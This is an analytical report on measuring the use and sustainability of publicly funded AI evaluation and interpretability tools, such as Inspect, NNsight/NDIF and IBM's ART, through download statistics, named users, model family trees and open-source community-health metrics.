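Even a package's publisher can be hard to establish. An earlier list from the UK AI Security Institute credited Petri, a framework for testing whether models behave as intended, to Anthropic. The current list uses the same description for Inspect Petri and credits it to Meridian. PyPI's author field for Inspect Evals still names the institute, although Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the package. Whether such a package counts as external depends on the date, so an evaluator needs to choose a date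 for classifying publishers.

### Use that leaves no public trace

A perfect index would have corrected the zeros but still missed much of Inspect's use. For example, two of the institute's sandboxes, which isolate untrusted code while a test runs, have only placeholder entries on the PyPI registry, with instructions to install from the source code on GitHub. PyPI doesn't log those installations.

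Other users work offline. The UK AI Security Institute page for Inspect Evals explains how to prepare test data for a machine without network access by downloading it on a connected machine and copying it across. A security agency could install Inspect the same way, and PyPI would log one download for an entire laboratory.

Many tests never become public. Published test questions can end up in the training data of the next model, which may then do well because it has seen the answers. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep their best tests private, and openbench advertises support for doing so. People can also run a ready-made test from Inspect Evals just by typing a command, without writing any code or publishing a package.

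Asking users to register themselves doesn't necessarily help identify them. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes Inspect and invites people who have used it to submit a use case, but the entry had none. Since Inspect plainly has users, the empty entry suggests that they are unwilling to fill in the form.

### What a download count records

When someone installs Inspect with pip, Python's standard installer, pip first looks for a saved copy on the machine. If there is none, it requests the file from PyPI, whose servers log the request. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that each log entry includes the time, the project, the version, the installer and the version of Python. A download count is the number of these entries, so a hundred downloads could come from a hundred people or from one machine that requested the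 file a hundred times. The count also doesn't show whether anyone ran the software.

Many downloads are automated. Many software teams use continuous integration (CI), which tests their code automatically after every change, often on a new cloud machine that has to install everything again. These machines often use a pinned version, an exact release the team has fixed so that an update can't break its work. Dependents add downloads too, because anyone who installs lighteval also gets Inspect, even if they then run their tests another way.

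Mirrors, which are copies of the registry, can raise the download count by fetching releases that nobody wants, or lower it by serving a whole company from a single download. Pip also lowers it by reusing saved copies.

Suppose that laboratory A has 10 researchers and 200 automated test runs a day, each of which downloads Inspect. Laboratory B has 100 researchers but gets its software through an internal mirror that downloads each release once. Inspect had 10 releases in August 2026, according to the release history in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). Laboratory A would account for 6,200 downloads that month and laboratory B for about 10, although B has ten times as many users. (The laboratories are invented.)

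PyPI stopped displaying download counts for reasons like these. The Python Packaging User Guide adds that a changing number on every page would make it harder to serve saved copies of those pages, and that popularity is a poor guide to quality. The download logs are still public, and other sites calculate counts from them. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai* warns that its figures may include CI and mirror traffic.

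An analyst can filter the logs to count only downloads made through pip, which excludes the programs that maintain mirrors. In the guide's example, the testing tool pytest had 26,190,085 downloads in 30 days, of which 24,334,215 came through pip. CI machines also use pip, so most of the problem remains. The filter would also exclude people who use uv, a newer installer that Inspect's documentation supports. For older tools, a fault in the logging system made counts from before 26 July 2018 about ten times too low, which could make early growth in a tool like ART look much faster than it was.

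### Inspect's download figures

By the second half of 2026, Inspect had 115,513,499 downloads in total and 3,685,829 in the latest 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* (2026). The page also ranks versions by their share of downloads over the last quarter. The top version had 1.5 million downloads, or 6.2%, which implies about 24 million for the quarter, and the other versions' shares imply the same total. The page's chart shows a "selected total" of 48.14 million, about twice as many. This figure probably counts each download twice, because the chart has one line for all versions and another for versions whose number starts with 0, which includes every version of Inspect.

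| Source | Period | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosyste.ms | One month, to September 2025 | 1.9 million |
| DepScope | One week, to July 2026 | 3.3 million |
| pepy.tech | One quarter in 2026 | about 24 million |
| pepy.tech | The last 30 days of that quarter | 3.7 million |
| pepy.tech | All time | 115.5 million |

The second row comes from DepScope's *inspect-ai* (2026), which gives 3,331,298 downloads in a week. A few weeks or months later, Inspect took 30 days to reach a similar number. The pepy.tech figures show the same drop, with 24 million downloads in the whole quarter and 3.7 million in the last 30 days. The first 60 days therefore had about 20 million, or 10 million per 30 days, so downloads fell by more than 60%. Most of Inspect's users probably didn't leave over the summer. A few organisations could have caused the drop by changing how their automated systems install software.

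An evaluator could get very different trends from these figures. Comparing the month in 2025 with the last 30 days on pepy.tech suggests that use nearly doubled, while the week in July suggests that it grew more than sevenfold.

The version shares also suggest automated downloads. The most downloaded version, 0.3.207, came out on 16 April 2026 and was replaced three days later. The quarter can't have begun before the middle of May, because pepy.tech also ranks a version from 16 August. Version 0.3.207 was therefore at least a month old, and already replaced, when it was downloaded about 1.5 million times. By default, pip normally installs the newest version that works on the user's machine, so the likely explanation is automated systems with pinned versions. Version 0.3.170, from February, still had 293,700 downloads.

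About 79% of the quarter's downloads went to versions outside the top eight. Since each of those versions had at most 293,700 downloads, at least 65 versions must have shared the 18.9 million. The downloads could come from many teams that pinned different versions, or from mirrors and security scanners fetching old releases. They would be good news for the institute in the first case and meaningless in the second, but the total doesn't show which is true.

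Some registries count the internet addresses that downloads come from, but this doesn't reliably show how many people use a package. Bioconductor, a registry of biology software for the language R, publishes such counts for INSPEcT, a package unrelated to the institute's tool. Bioconductor's *Download stats for software package INSPEcT* (2026) reports 8,214 downloads from 2,652 addresses in September 2026. The monthly address counts from January to November add up to 13,654, and 13,238 different addresses appeared over the whole period. Hardly any address therefore came back in a later month, although a regular user's would be expected to. Many probably belonged to short-lived cloud machines or to home connections whose addresses change. Address counts can also understate the number of users, because a university can put hundreds of people behind one address.

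Millions of downloads a month mean that automated systems fetch Inspect routinely, and somebody had to set those systems up. The download figures don't show how many people did so, or whether any of them were testing for dangerous behaviour.

### Named users

Named users provide slower but more useful evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave up its own evaluation framework after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. It mentioned secure sandboxes and interpretability tools, which it said "would take us months to build ourselves". METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, has built a cloud platform on Inspect, and a member of its technical staff called the tool "absolutely central" to its evaluations. The institute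 says other government institutions have also adopted Inspect, but it doesn't name them.

Apollo's switch is better evidence of Inspect's value than a large number of downloads. Apollo already had a working framework, spent three months on the comparison and then did the work of moving, which an organisation wouldn't do unless it expected to benefit. Its account also suggests that without Inspect, Apollo would have kept testing models with its own framework, so the benefit is the improvement over that framework, not the whole of Apollo's work.

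The weakness of these examples is that the institute chose them for a post promoting its own software. A funder's announcement is unlikely to include organisations that tried Inspect and went back to something else. The institute could have written the same post whether three out of four organisations had stayed after a trial or three out of forty. The claim about other governments is the weakest because they are unnamed, so nobody can ask them what they use Inspect for.

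Public records back up some of the claims. The code for METR's platform, Hawk, is public on GitHub and shows how it uses Inspect. The evidence for Apollo is less direct. The Ecosyste.ms record from September 2025 lists the accounts that had reported problems with Inspect or proposed changes to it, and seven have "apollo" in their names. Another account, whose name ends in "anthropic", had proposed nine changes, which suggests that someone at Anthropic was also working with the tool. Anyone can choose an account name, but seven fake Apollo accounts seem unlikely.

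These accounts are also a better starting point for interviews than the institute's own list. By September 2025, 192 accounts had opened issues, meaning that they had reported a problem or asked for something. An evaluator could draw a random sample, leave out the institute's staff, and ask each person the same questions:

- What did you use before Inspect?
- How many evaluations did you run with it last month?
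- What would you do if it disappeared?
- Has the institute ever paid you or your employer?

People who opened one issue and never posted again should stay in the sample, since they may have given up on Inspect. The sample would still leave out satisfied users who never had a reason to write and organisations that don't let their staff post in public. Those organisations may well include the governments that the institute mentions.

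### Searching public code for imports

A Python script that uses Inspect usually imports it near the top, with a line such as "from inspect_ai import eval". An evaluator can search public repositories for such lines. This finds research scripts that a dependency index would miss because they are not published as packages and have no requirements file.

A code search for "import inspect" would return mostly scripts that have nothing to do with AI, because Python comes with a module called inspect, which programmers use to examine their own code. Searching for "inspect_ai" avoids this, but the results still include copies of Inspect itself. Its repository had 286 forks (copies under other accounts) in September 2025, and each full copy contains all of Inspect's own import lines. The results also include course exercises and abandoned experiments.

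The search also misses users whose code has no import line. Someone who runs a ready-made test from the command line doesn't need one, and neither does someone who uses Inspect through lighteval or openbench. Private repositories don't appear in the results.

There is no general error rate for this method, because it depends on the tool's name and on how people use it. An evaluator has to measure two rates for each tool. Precision is the share of results that are real users, and recall is the share of real users that the search finds. Together they give a corrected estimate:

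**users ≈ results × precision ÷ recall**

Suppose a search returns 1,000 repositories (the numbers here are invented). The evaluator opens 100 of them at random and finds that 60 contain real evaluations by outsiders, so precision is about 60% and the results include about 600 real users. To estimate recall, the evaluator takes 50 users known from another source, such as the interviews, and finds that the search caught 20 of them. Recall is then 40%, and the estimated total is 600 ÷ 0.4 = 1,500 users.

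That estimate is very uncertain. With only 50 known users, the true recall could easily be anywhere from 26% to 54%, which puts the estimate between about 1,100 and 2,300 even if the precision is exactly right. The estimate is probably also too low. Users who are easy to find in one public source are likely to be easy to find in another, and a secretive laboratory would be missing from both, so the measured recall will be too high.

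### Counting mentions in papers

Research papers can show what people used a tool for, which import lines rarely do. The simplest method is to count formal citations, but researchers often name software in the text without citing it. Howison and Bullard (2016), in *Software in the scientific literature*, read a random sample of 90 biology articles and found that 31% to 43% of software mentions came with a formal citation. If AI researchers cite software at similar rates, a citation count would miss more than half of the mentions. They may not, since citation habits differ between fields and may have changed in the ten years since.

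Citations of Inspect are also hard to collect. The citation file in its repository lists the UK AI Security Institute as the author and 10 May 2024 as the release date, but the organisation was still called the AI Safety Institute on that date. The OECD catalogue uses a third form of the name, "AI Security Institute, UK". A citation database could easily treat these as different works by different authors.

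A full-text search finds informal mentions of Inspect, but it also finds the ordinary verb "inspect" and biology papers about a different program called INSPEcT. An evaluator could search for "Inspect AI", "inspect_ai" and the address of the repository, then read a sample of the results to estimate what share refer to the tool. The evaluator should also record whether and how each paper used the tool, since some authors will have run their main experiment on Inspect and others will only have listed it among frameworks they didn't use.

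Counting papers understates use by companies and security agencies, which publish much less of their work than academics do. Papers also appear months after the work, so a count made in the first year of a grant will be low even if the tool is popular.

Adding the results of these methods together would count some organisations more than once. METR, for example, would count at least three times, because it makes an add-on, appears in the institute's post and has public code that uses Inspect. A single list of organisations, with the evidence for each, avoids this and shows where the only evidence is the institute's own statement.

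## Open-weight models and the interpretability tools that need them

A test written in Inspect needs only a model's answers, so an evaluator can run it on a commercial model through the company's online service. NNsight lets a researcher read or change the numbers a language model computes between the question and the answer. Each of the model's layers transforms these numbers in turn, using the model's weights, the billions of parameters set during training. The researcher therefore needs access to a computer that holds the weights and allows such experiments.

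In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) prompt Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, with "The truth is the". They then set three neurons (single numbers in a layer's list of values) in layer 16 to 10. This inverts the meaning of the output, so the model produces, for instance, "lie" instead of "truth".

Outsiders can't inspect the internal workings of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the commercial services only accept inputs and return outputs, as NDIF's *The Fabric* points out. Independent interpretability research therefore depends on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When a company releases such a model, or stops releasing them, the value of a publicly funded tool can change even if its code stays the same.

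Package graphs can show that a package on PyPI depends on NNsight, but not which model the package's users study, because they usually download the model from a separate site run by Hugging Face. The graphs also don't record which models are modified copies of others. Hugging Face's own data include some of this missing information.

### How Hugging Face counts model downloads

One model can consist of dozens of files, so Hugging Face counts only requests for a few "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. The default is config.json, a small file that describes the model's structure. Every request for a query file counts as a download, even one that only asks for information about the file. For models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, every GGUF file counts, so copying a whole repository with ten of them adds ten downloads.

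The rules can also miss downloads. A user who fetches only the weights may never request a query file, in which case the site records no download, according to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* NNsight can cause the opposite error. Before sending an experiment to NDIF, it fetches the model's structure, but not its weights, from Hugging Face. This probably involves config.json, so the site may record a download even though the researcher never downloaded the model.

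The public download figures count requests rather than people. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, a paid extra, gives organisations that publish models more detailed logs. A developer who saved the public figures daily reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that even the all-time totals sometimes fell overnight. An evaluator who wants to measure a trend should save the figures from the start of the grant.

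Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used the internal logs. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads. Old models still looked too popular. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program that runs language models, kept downloading a small old model called OPT-125M. To correct for this, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

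That filter suits a study of which models are popular, but it would be a mistake for interpretability tools, because researchers may study an old model for years. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features models including GPT-J, from 2021, and Llama-3.1-405B, from 2024.

Downloads can also understate use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a company may download a model once and then serve all its customers from its own machines. Even so, the report found that downloads followed the same trends as its other usage data. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) notes that a model with many downloads may not appear in any public application.

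### Family trees of models

Most developers who publish a model start from someone else's. They can name this parent model in a tag on their own model's page, and researchers use these tags to draw family trees. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and found a usable link to a parent for 750,495 of them, or 29%. After cleaning the data, they had a network of 685,139 models and 682,785 links.

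| Type of model | What the developer does | Number in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Publishes a model with no recorded parent | 61,386 |
| Fine-tuned | Trains the parent's weights further on new data | 243,502 |
| Adapter | Leaves the parent's weights alone and trains a small addition | 270,177 |
| Quantized | Stores the weights less precisely to save memory | 124,908 |
| Merged | Combines the weights of several models without training | 14,455 |

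The five numbers sum to more than the total, presumably because some models belong to more than one type. A single connected group contained 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the network, while most models had few or no descendants.

Wei and colleagues also measured whether a new model drew developers away from its parent. They looked at the models that appeared in the 90 days after its release and calculated

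**disruption = (X − Z) ÷ (X + Y + Z)**

where X is the number built only on the new model, Z the number built only on its parent, and Y the number built on both. With X = 3, Y = 1 and Z = 2, the score is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. The average for 29,286 models was −0.53, so developers mostly went on building on the parent.

A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's structure, so an interpretability tool that works on a popular base model should also work on most of its fine-tuned descendants. Maintainers can therefore cover much of the network of models by supporting a few base models well. For the same reason, an evaluator should usually credit downloads of a modified model to its base model, as Longpre and colleagues did in some of their analyses. This makes a large difference because three groups that mainly repackage other people's models received over 22% of the downloads of models created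 in the latest year.

An earlier study, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), covered 1.86 million models. One family tree, which starts with a model from IBM's Granite series, contains 146 descendants over five generations. The study compared descriptive data, such as licences, languages and tasks, across related models. Relatives resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than either was to the parent. Developers tended to make the same kinds of change. Licences became more permissive, sometimes against the parent's terms, lists of supported languages shrank towards English, and documentation shrank to about half the length of the parent's. Because the study compared only labels, it doesn't show that an interpretability result for the parent also holds for its descendants.

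### Missing links

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name their parent, which agrees with the 29% above. The studies conflict on documentation. Horwitz and colleagues report that over 60% of models have none, whereas Laufer and colleagues found a model card, the site's standard description, for 67%. The difference may partly reflect what each study counts as documentation, since the shortest card in Laufer and colleagues' study had 11 characters and software had generated many others.

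The number of recorded links is just as uncertain. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot with 3.02 million links among about 1.86 million models. Seven months later, Wei and colleagues started with a larger set of models but kept less than a quarter as many links. Developers are unlikely to have deleted most of their tags, so the difference probably comes from how each team extracted and cleaned the data. An evaluator comparing two years has to use the same method for both.

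Some important relations have no tag. Hugging Face's data don't link Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to its predecessor Qwen2. Laufer and colleagues also had to treat different sizes of the same Qwen release as separate families. Horwitz and colleagues propose inferring missing relations from the weights themselves. This is difficult because developers can reorder a model's neurons, which changes the stored weights but not the model's behaviour. Existing methods also can't handle millions of models.

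Even a complete family tree of models would leave out interpretability research, because a researcher who studies Llama's internals produces a paper and perhaps some code, but no new model. A funder can use family trees to see which models a tool ought to support, but needs data from the tool's own service to find out whether anyone uses the tool on those models.

### How NDIF runs an experiment

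By August 2025 NSF had committed $6.2 million of the $9 million it announced for NDIF. The service probably costs more than the award. Its computers are part of Delta, a University of Illinois system that belongs to NSF's general computing programme, and HigherGov records that Northeastern plans no subawards to other institutions. An evaluator would have to ask NSF how much of the computing is paid for from another budget. Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, also supported several people who wrote the NNsight paper.

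Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how a remote experiment works:

1. The researcher writes the experiment in Python on a laptop. NNsight doesn't run the commands yet. It records them as a graph of which internal values to read, what to calculate from them, and which values to replace.
2. NNsight turns the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF's server.
3. The server passes it to the machines that are already running the requested model. If the model is too large for one chip, each chip holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph.
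4. The model runs with the researcher's steps inserted at the chosen points.
5. The server tells the laptop that the experiment has finished, and the laptop fetches only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The experiment doesn't permanently change the model, so many researchers can share one copy. They also don't have to load the weights, which takes longer for larger models. In the team's tests, remote experiments were faster than local ones for models with three billion parameters or more.

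### What the server can count

Users need an account to send remote requests, and each request specifies a model and contains the experiment. If NDIF keeps these records, it can count researchers and their universities, see which models they study, and check how many return after their first month. It can also separate experiments that only read a model's internal values from those that change them. PyPI's data include none of this, and they also exclude people who use Workbench, NDIF's web application, because they run experiments from a browser without installing anything.

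Logs from the shared machines exclude researchers who run NNsight on their own hardware, and the machines are open only to users with an American affiliation or collaborator. The logs can also overcount new researchers, since a class of forty students would be counted as forty researchers unless someone checked.

NDIF doesn't publish how many users it has. The counters on its home page cover papers, code repositories, GitHub stars and GPUs (the chips that run the models). As the funder, NSF is well placed to ask for monthly totals of users and experiments by model, which wouldn't reveal what any individual was working on.

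By April 2026, NDIF publicly listed 32 papers under research using the service. The team asks authors to email it about their work, and its GitHub page includes an automated pipeline that finds and catalogues papers "citing or using" NDIF or NNsight. As with Inspect, an evaluator should separate papers that only mention NNsight from those that use it. The papers that use it can be divided further by whether their experiments ran on NDIF's machines or elsewhere.

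Dividing the $6.2 million by 32 papers gives about $193,000 per paper. This is a poor measure of return, because the money also pays for training and for work that had not yet led to papers, and some of the 32 would have been published anyway using another library. GitHub stars are even less informative, because a star doesn't show that anyone ran an experiment. NNsight had 891 stars in April 2026, and Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* later listed 951.

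### Old models, computing power and new architectures

A better measure would be the number of papers on models that their authors couldn't have studied otherwise. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues provide a baseline. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each, along with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40%. Much better open models came out during that time, which suggests that cost and engineering were holding researchers back. If NDIF works as intended, papers by its users should study stronger models than papers by comparable researchers who don't use it.

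Studying large open-weight models takes hardware as well as software. At the usual precision, a model with 530 billion parameters takes about 1 terabyte of GPU memory, and Llama-3.1-405B takes about 0.8. NDIF has one machine with eight H200 chips, which hold about 1.1 terabytes in total, and six machines with four smaller chips each. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, would need about 2 terabytes. However good NNsight's code is, NDIF's users couldn't study a model of that size at that precision on the project's largest machine.

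NDIF has at least made the choice of models more flexible. In September 2025 the NDIF team (2025) recruited users for a pilot that let them request other models from Hugging Face, and the site now offers models on demand. This helps researchers who want a model the team didn't choose, but it adds no memory.

Tools also have to keep up with changes in which models people use. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the new models that developers derived from them. By February 2026, Llama's share of new derivatives had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44% in August 2024, while Qwen's had risen to 69% from 1% in January 2024. A tool that worked only on Llama would have lost three-quarters of its coverage of new derivatives in 18 months, even if its quality had stayed the same.

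NNsight works with any model written in PyTorch. TransformerLens, an older interpretability library, converts each model's weights to a standard format. This lets researchers reuse their code across models, but somebody has to write the conversion for each new architecture (the plan of a model's layers and connections). The conversion probably also explains why TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B in tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, while NNsight took 6 seconds.

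NNsight leaves more of the adaptation to its users. The script that makes Llama say "lie" refers to a component of layer 16 by name. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative versions of that component and uses only a few of them for each word. The researcher would have to decide which ones to change, and the choice might differ from word to word. Mixture-of-experts models accounted for only 1.6% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' 2025 data, but that share had grown about sevenfold.

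An evaluator should therefore treat adaptation and computing as running costs. If a grant pays only for writing the tool, the tool loses value with each new generation of models unless a later grant or volunteers keep it up to date.

### Whether the results carry over to closed models

Interpretability research would have limited value for safety if it applied only to models that researchers can download, because the strongest models are closed. Supporters of open tools can answer that large language models are similar enough for a method developed on one to work on another. Anthropic's internal system Garçon lends this some support. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name it as one of the two earlier systems most similar to theirs, since it lets the company's researchers inspect and modify large models on remote machines. People who have the weights of a closed model can evidently run the same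 kind of experiment on it.

Methods are more likely than individual findings to carry over to other models. Claude has no neurons with the same numbers and functions as the three in Llama-3.1-8B, but changing a few neurons and watching the output could work on both models. Even methods may fail on much larger models, though, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues justify NDIF partly on the grounds that some capabilities appear only in the largest ones. A funder has less reason to pay for access to large models the more strongly it believes that results from small ones carry over.

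Garçon is also weak evidence for a return on NNsight. Anthropic had this tool of its own by 2021, before the NSF award, so it didn't need a public one. A method that outsiders develop with NNsight could still help Anthropic, but only the company's staff could apply it to Claude's internals. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) objects that independent researchers can't examine closed models for themselves. The NNsight team has suggested that companies give outsiders this kind of access while keeping the weights secret, which it considers technically feasible.

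Without any company's help, researchers can partly test whether methods developed on open models also work on closed ones. They could develop a method on Llama, then try it with the same settings on a Qwen model and on a mixture-of-experts model released later. A method that fails on other open models is unlikely to work on closed ones. Success would be encouraging but less conclusive, since closed models may differ in size and training in ways that outsiders can't check. The most direct evidence would be a report from a company's researchers on how a method first published on an open model performed on their closed models, including any failures.

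## Measuring the health of a project's community

Inspect and NNsight both need work whenever new kinds of model appear, so their value in a few years depends on whether anyone is still maintaining them. Evaluators try to judge this from a project's public record of proposed changes, problem reports and releases. Their shared definitions of metrics come mostly from CHAOSS (Community Health Analytics Open Source Software), a Linux Foundation project. As Nesbitt (2026) explains in *CHAOSS metrics in 2026*, CHAOSS writes these definitions down so that two dashboards reporting an "issue response time" calculate the same thing.

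### The main measures

A programmer who wants to change a project on GitHub opens a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the code or closes it without merging. CHAOSS calls pull requests "change requests", but CHAOSS (2019) called them "reviews", so older dashboards may use that name. The last column below shows the measures for Inspect, based on the ecosyste.ms record as of September 2025.

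| Measure | What it counts | Usual reading | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Accounts that contributed | More people who could take over | 155 accounts with pull requests |
| Change requests | Pull requests opened | People are doing work for the project | 1,613 |
| Change requests accepted | Pull requests merged | The project welcomes contributions | 1,218 of the 1,332 closed |
| Time to close | Average time from opening to closing | Maintainers are attentive | 24 hours for pull requests, 9.5 days for issues |
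| Release frequency | New versions in a period | Someone is looking after the code | 128 in 17 months |
| Contributor Absence Factor | Fewest people who did half the work | A low number is a risk | 2 |

CHAOSS used to call the last measure the bus factor, after the question of how many people a bus would have to hit before the project stalled. CHAOSS's *Contributor Absence Factor* gives an example with eight people who made 1,000, 433, 343, 332, 202, 90, 42 and 33 contributions. The total is 2,475, and half is 1,237.5. The top contributor made fewer than that, but the top two together made 1,433, so the factor is 2. The Elephant Factor is the same calculation with organisations in place of people.

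The average closing times in the ecosyste.ms record are probably too short, because they leave out items that closed late. The record implies, by subtraction, that Inspect had 281 open pull requests and 152 open issues on 5 September 2025, or 433 in total. GitHub's own counter, which includes both, had shown 75 a week earlier. The index probably hadn't gone back to check whether older items had closed. An evaluator who relied on the index would report a backlog almost six times too large.

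### Which measures predict survival

The number of contributors, which projects like to announce, predicts little. Nadia Asparouhova, who writes about open source, argues that it doesn't correlate with whether a project survives. A project with ten contributors may have ten regulars, or one maintainer and nine people who each fixed something once.

There is better evidence about the risk of relying on a few developers. CHAOSS's *Practitioner Guide* cites a 2019 study of popular GitHub projects by Avelino and colleagues. About 16% of the projects had lost all the developers they depended on. Of those, 59% didn't survive, and the rest found new developers. But such reliance is too common to identify which projects will fail. In earlier work on 133 popular projects, nearly two-thirds relied on one or two developers.

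Why people leave also matters. Tidelift's *Bus factor, boss factor, and the economics of disappearing maintainers* describes research that found a change of job was the strongest predictor that a contributor would stop. A project whose maintainers all work for one company can lose them all to a single budget cut. Tidelift concludes that the number of employers behind a project may matter more than the number of contributors.

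Pull requests, releases and closing times are weaker evidence about a project's future, since they show only that people are working on it now. A paid team can publish a release every week until its contract ends. Osborne and colleagues also cite Sophia Vargas, who reviewed ways of valuing open source and warned against relying too heavily on commits and lines of code. These measures leave out most of the social side of a project, including who makes decisions and who gets on with whom.

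### Who writes Inspect

Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, used two accounts, one with "aisi" in its name, to open 655 of the 1,613 pull requests. A second person, with the account dragonstyle, opened 345. Together they opened 1,000, or 62%.

Bitergia's *The Pony Factor* (2022) explains that an analyst has to combine each person's accounts before counting. Inspect's factor is 2 whether or not Allaire's accounts are combined, but the margin is narrow if they are kept separate. Allaire's main account and another contributor, dragonstyle, opened 820 pull requests, just above the 806.5 that make up half of the total. If fourteen of those had come from other accounts, the factor with separate accounts would have been 3, and Inspect would have looked healthier because its main author used two logins.

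The rest of the work is spread thinly across many accounts. Excluding those two people's pull requests and the 33 from Dependabot, a program that proposes dependency updates, 580 remain. The 12 most active remaining accounts opened at least half of these. Of the 155 accounts, 84 opened only one pull request each.

Contributions also seem to have become more concentrated as the community grew. The two main authors opened 56% of the pull requests made before September 2024 and 63% of those in the following year, so their output grew faster than that of other contributors.

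GitHub marks whether the author of a pull request is a collaborator, meaning someone with special access to the repository. Counting pull requests from non-collaborators overstates the outside help Inspect receives. Non-collaborators opened 494, but these appear to include Dependabot's 33 and about 112 from accounts with "aisi", "dsit" or "beis" in their names. The first two stand for the institute and its parent department, and BEIS is a former department whose GitHub account hosts Inspect. Excluding these pull requests leaves about 350 at most, or 22% of Inspect's total. Some of those will also have come from staff whose account names don't show where they work.

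In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 240 contributors to Inspect, up from "over 50" in November 2024. These figures may not be comparable with the 155 accounts from September 2025, even though 155 falls between them. The 155 include a bot, several people with more than one account, and people whose proposals the maintainers rejected. CHAOSS's broader definition of a contributor could also include people who report problems. By that definition, Inspect already had more than 250 contributing accounts in September 2025, nine months before the institute reported more than 240. To measure a trend, an evaluator should apply one definition to the repository's whole history.

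### When a government pays the core team

Two people doing 62% of the work would be worrying in a volunteer project, where they might burn out or lose interest. In a project with paid staff, this is partly expected, because people who work on a tool all week will open far more pull requests than users who fix one bug. Their employer can also hire replacements. Osborne and colleagues use Asparouhova's term "stadium" for a project in which a few developers serve many users, and this arrangement can last for years.

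openCode's *Contributor Absence Factor*, a check that projects can use to earn a quality badge, has a sample threshold of 2 over six months. Inspect would just pass if its recent pattern held. That pass would say nothing about the risk that matters most for a publicly funded team, which is that the same budget pays everyone.

The Elephant Factor measures this risk more directly. Allaire's two accounts and the others with "aisi", "dsit" or "beis" in their names opened 814 pull requests, slightly more than half of the total. If all these accounts count as the institute's, Inspect's Elephant Factor is 1.

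But Allaire's employer changed. *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) lists Allaire as a staff engineer at the UK AI Security Institute, and *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) describes the work as a sabbatical project. By June 2026 Allaire was at Meridian Labs, which the institute now names as Inspect's co-developer. Inspect still had ten releases in August 2026, after the person responsible for 41% of the pull requests had left the government.

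This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen if Allaire stopped working on Inspect, because Allaire didn't stop. An evaluator should find out who pays Meridian for its share of the work. If the institute does, Inspect is supported by two organisations but still has only one source of money.

In autumn 2025 the nonprofit Arcadia Impact maintained Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, under contract to the institute. According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a request to donors for $50,000, the team had asked the institute to pay for the equivalent of 3 full-time staff instead of 1.5. But budget constraints and a new requirement to include VAT reduced the funding to enough for 1.2.

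The team had promised contributors a first response to pull requests and bug reports within three days. It calculated that keeping this promise in more than 80% of cases would take at least 68 hours of engineering time. It expected to have fewer than 45, and predicted slower responses and a build-up of unresolved bugs. Donors provided the bridge funding, so the prediction went largely untested. Arcadia Impact was also asking for money when it made the prediction, and one of the testimonials it attached praised reviews that usually came within 24 hours. Still, the request shows that a decision about one contract could have nearly halted work on a collection that several governments use, a risk that no absence factor would reveal.

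### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox after DARPA

DARPA's programme was due to wind down by the end of September 2024, though IBM's own contract may have ended on a different date.

IBM's toolbox, ART, developed quickly at first, going from version 1.0 to 1.4 in a year, around the time the DARPA contract began. Judging by the release list on the package-hosting site Cloudsmith, it had three releases between about June and September 2024 and two more by about January 2025. Version 1.20.0 came next, followed by 1.20.1 on 7 July 2025. In June 2026, 1.20.1 was still the newest version listed on pepy.tech.

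Releases continued at a similar pace for about ten months after the money was due to end, then stopped for at least eleven. The later releases made substantive changes. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* lists two new attacks and a new method for detecting altered inputs, much like the additions in version 1.17.0, released while DARPA was still paying. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, the next version added support for newer object-detection models and a new robustness score. It also dropped support for two old machine-learning frameworks, which would make the library easier to maintain.

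The commit record is consistent with this. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, an automated assessment from June 2026, dates the last push of code to 12 December 2025. A push can come from a bot or go to an unfinished side branch, so it doesn't prove that a maintainer was still working on the project.

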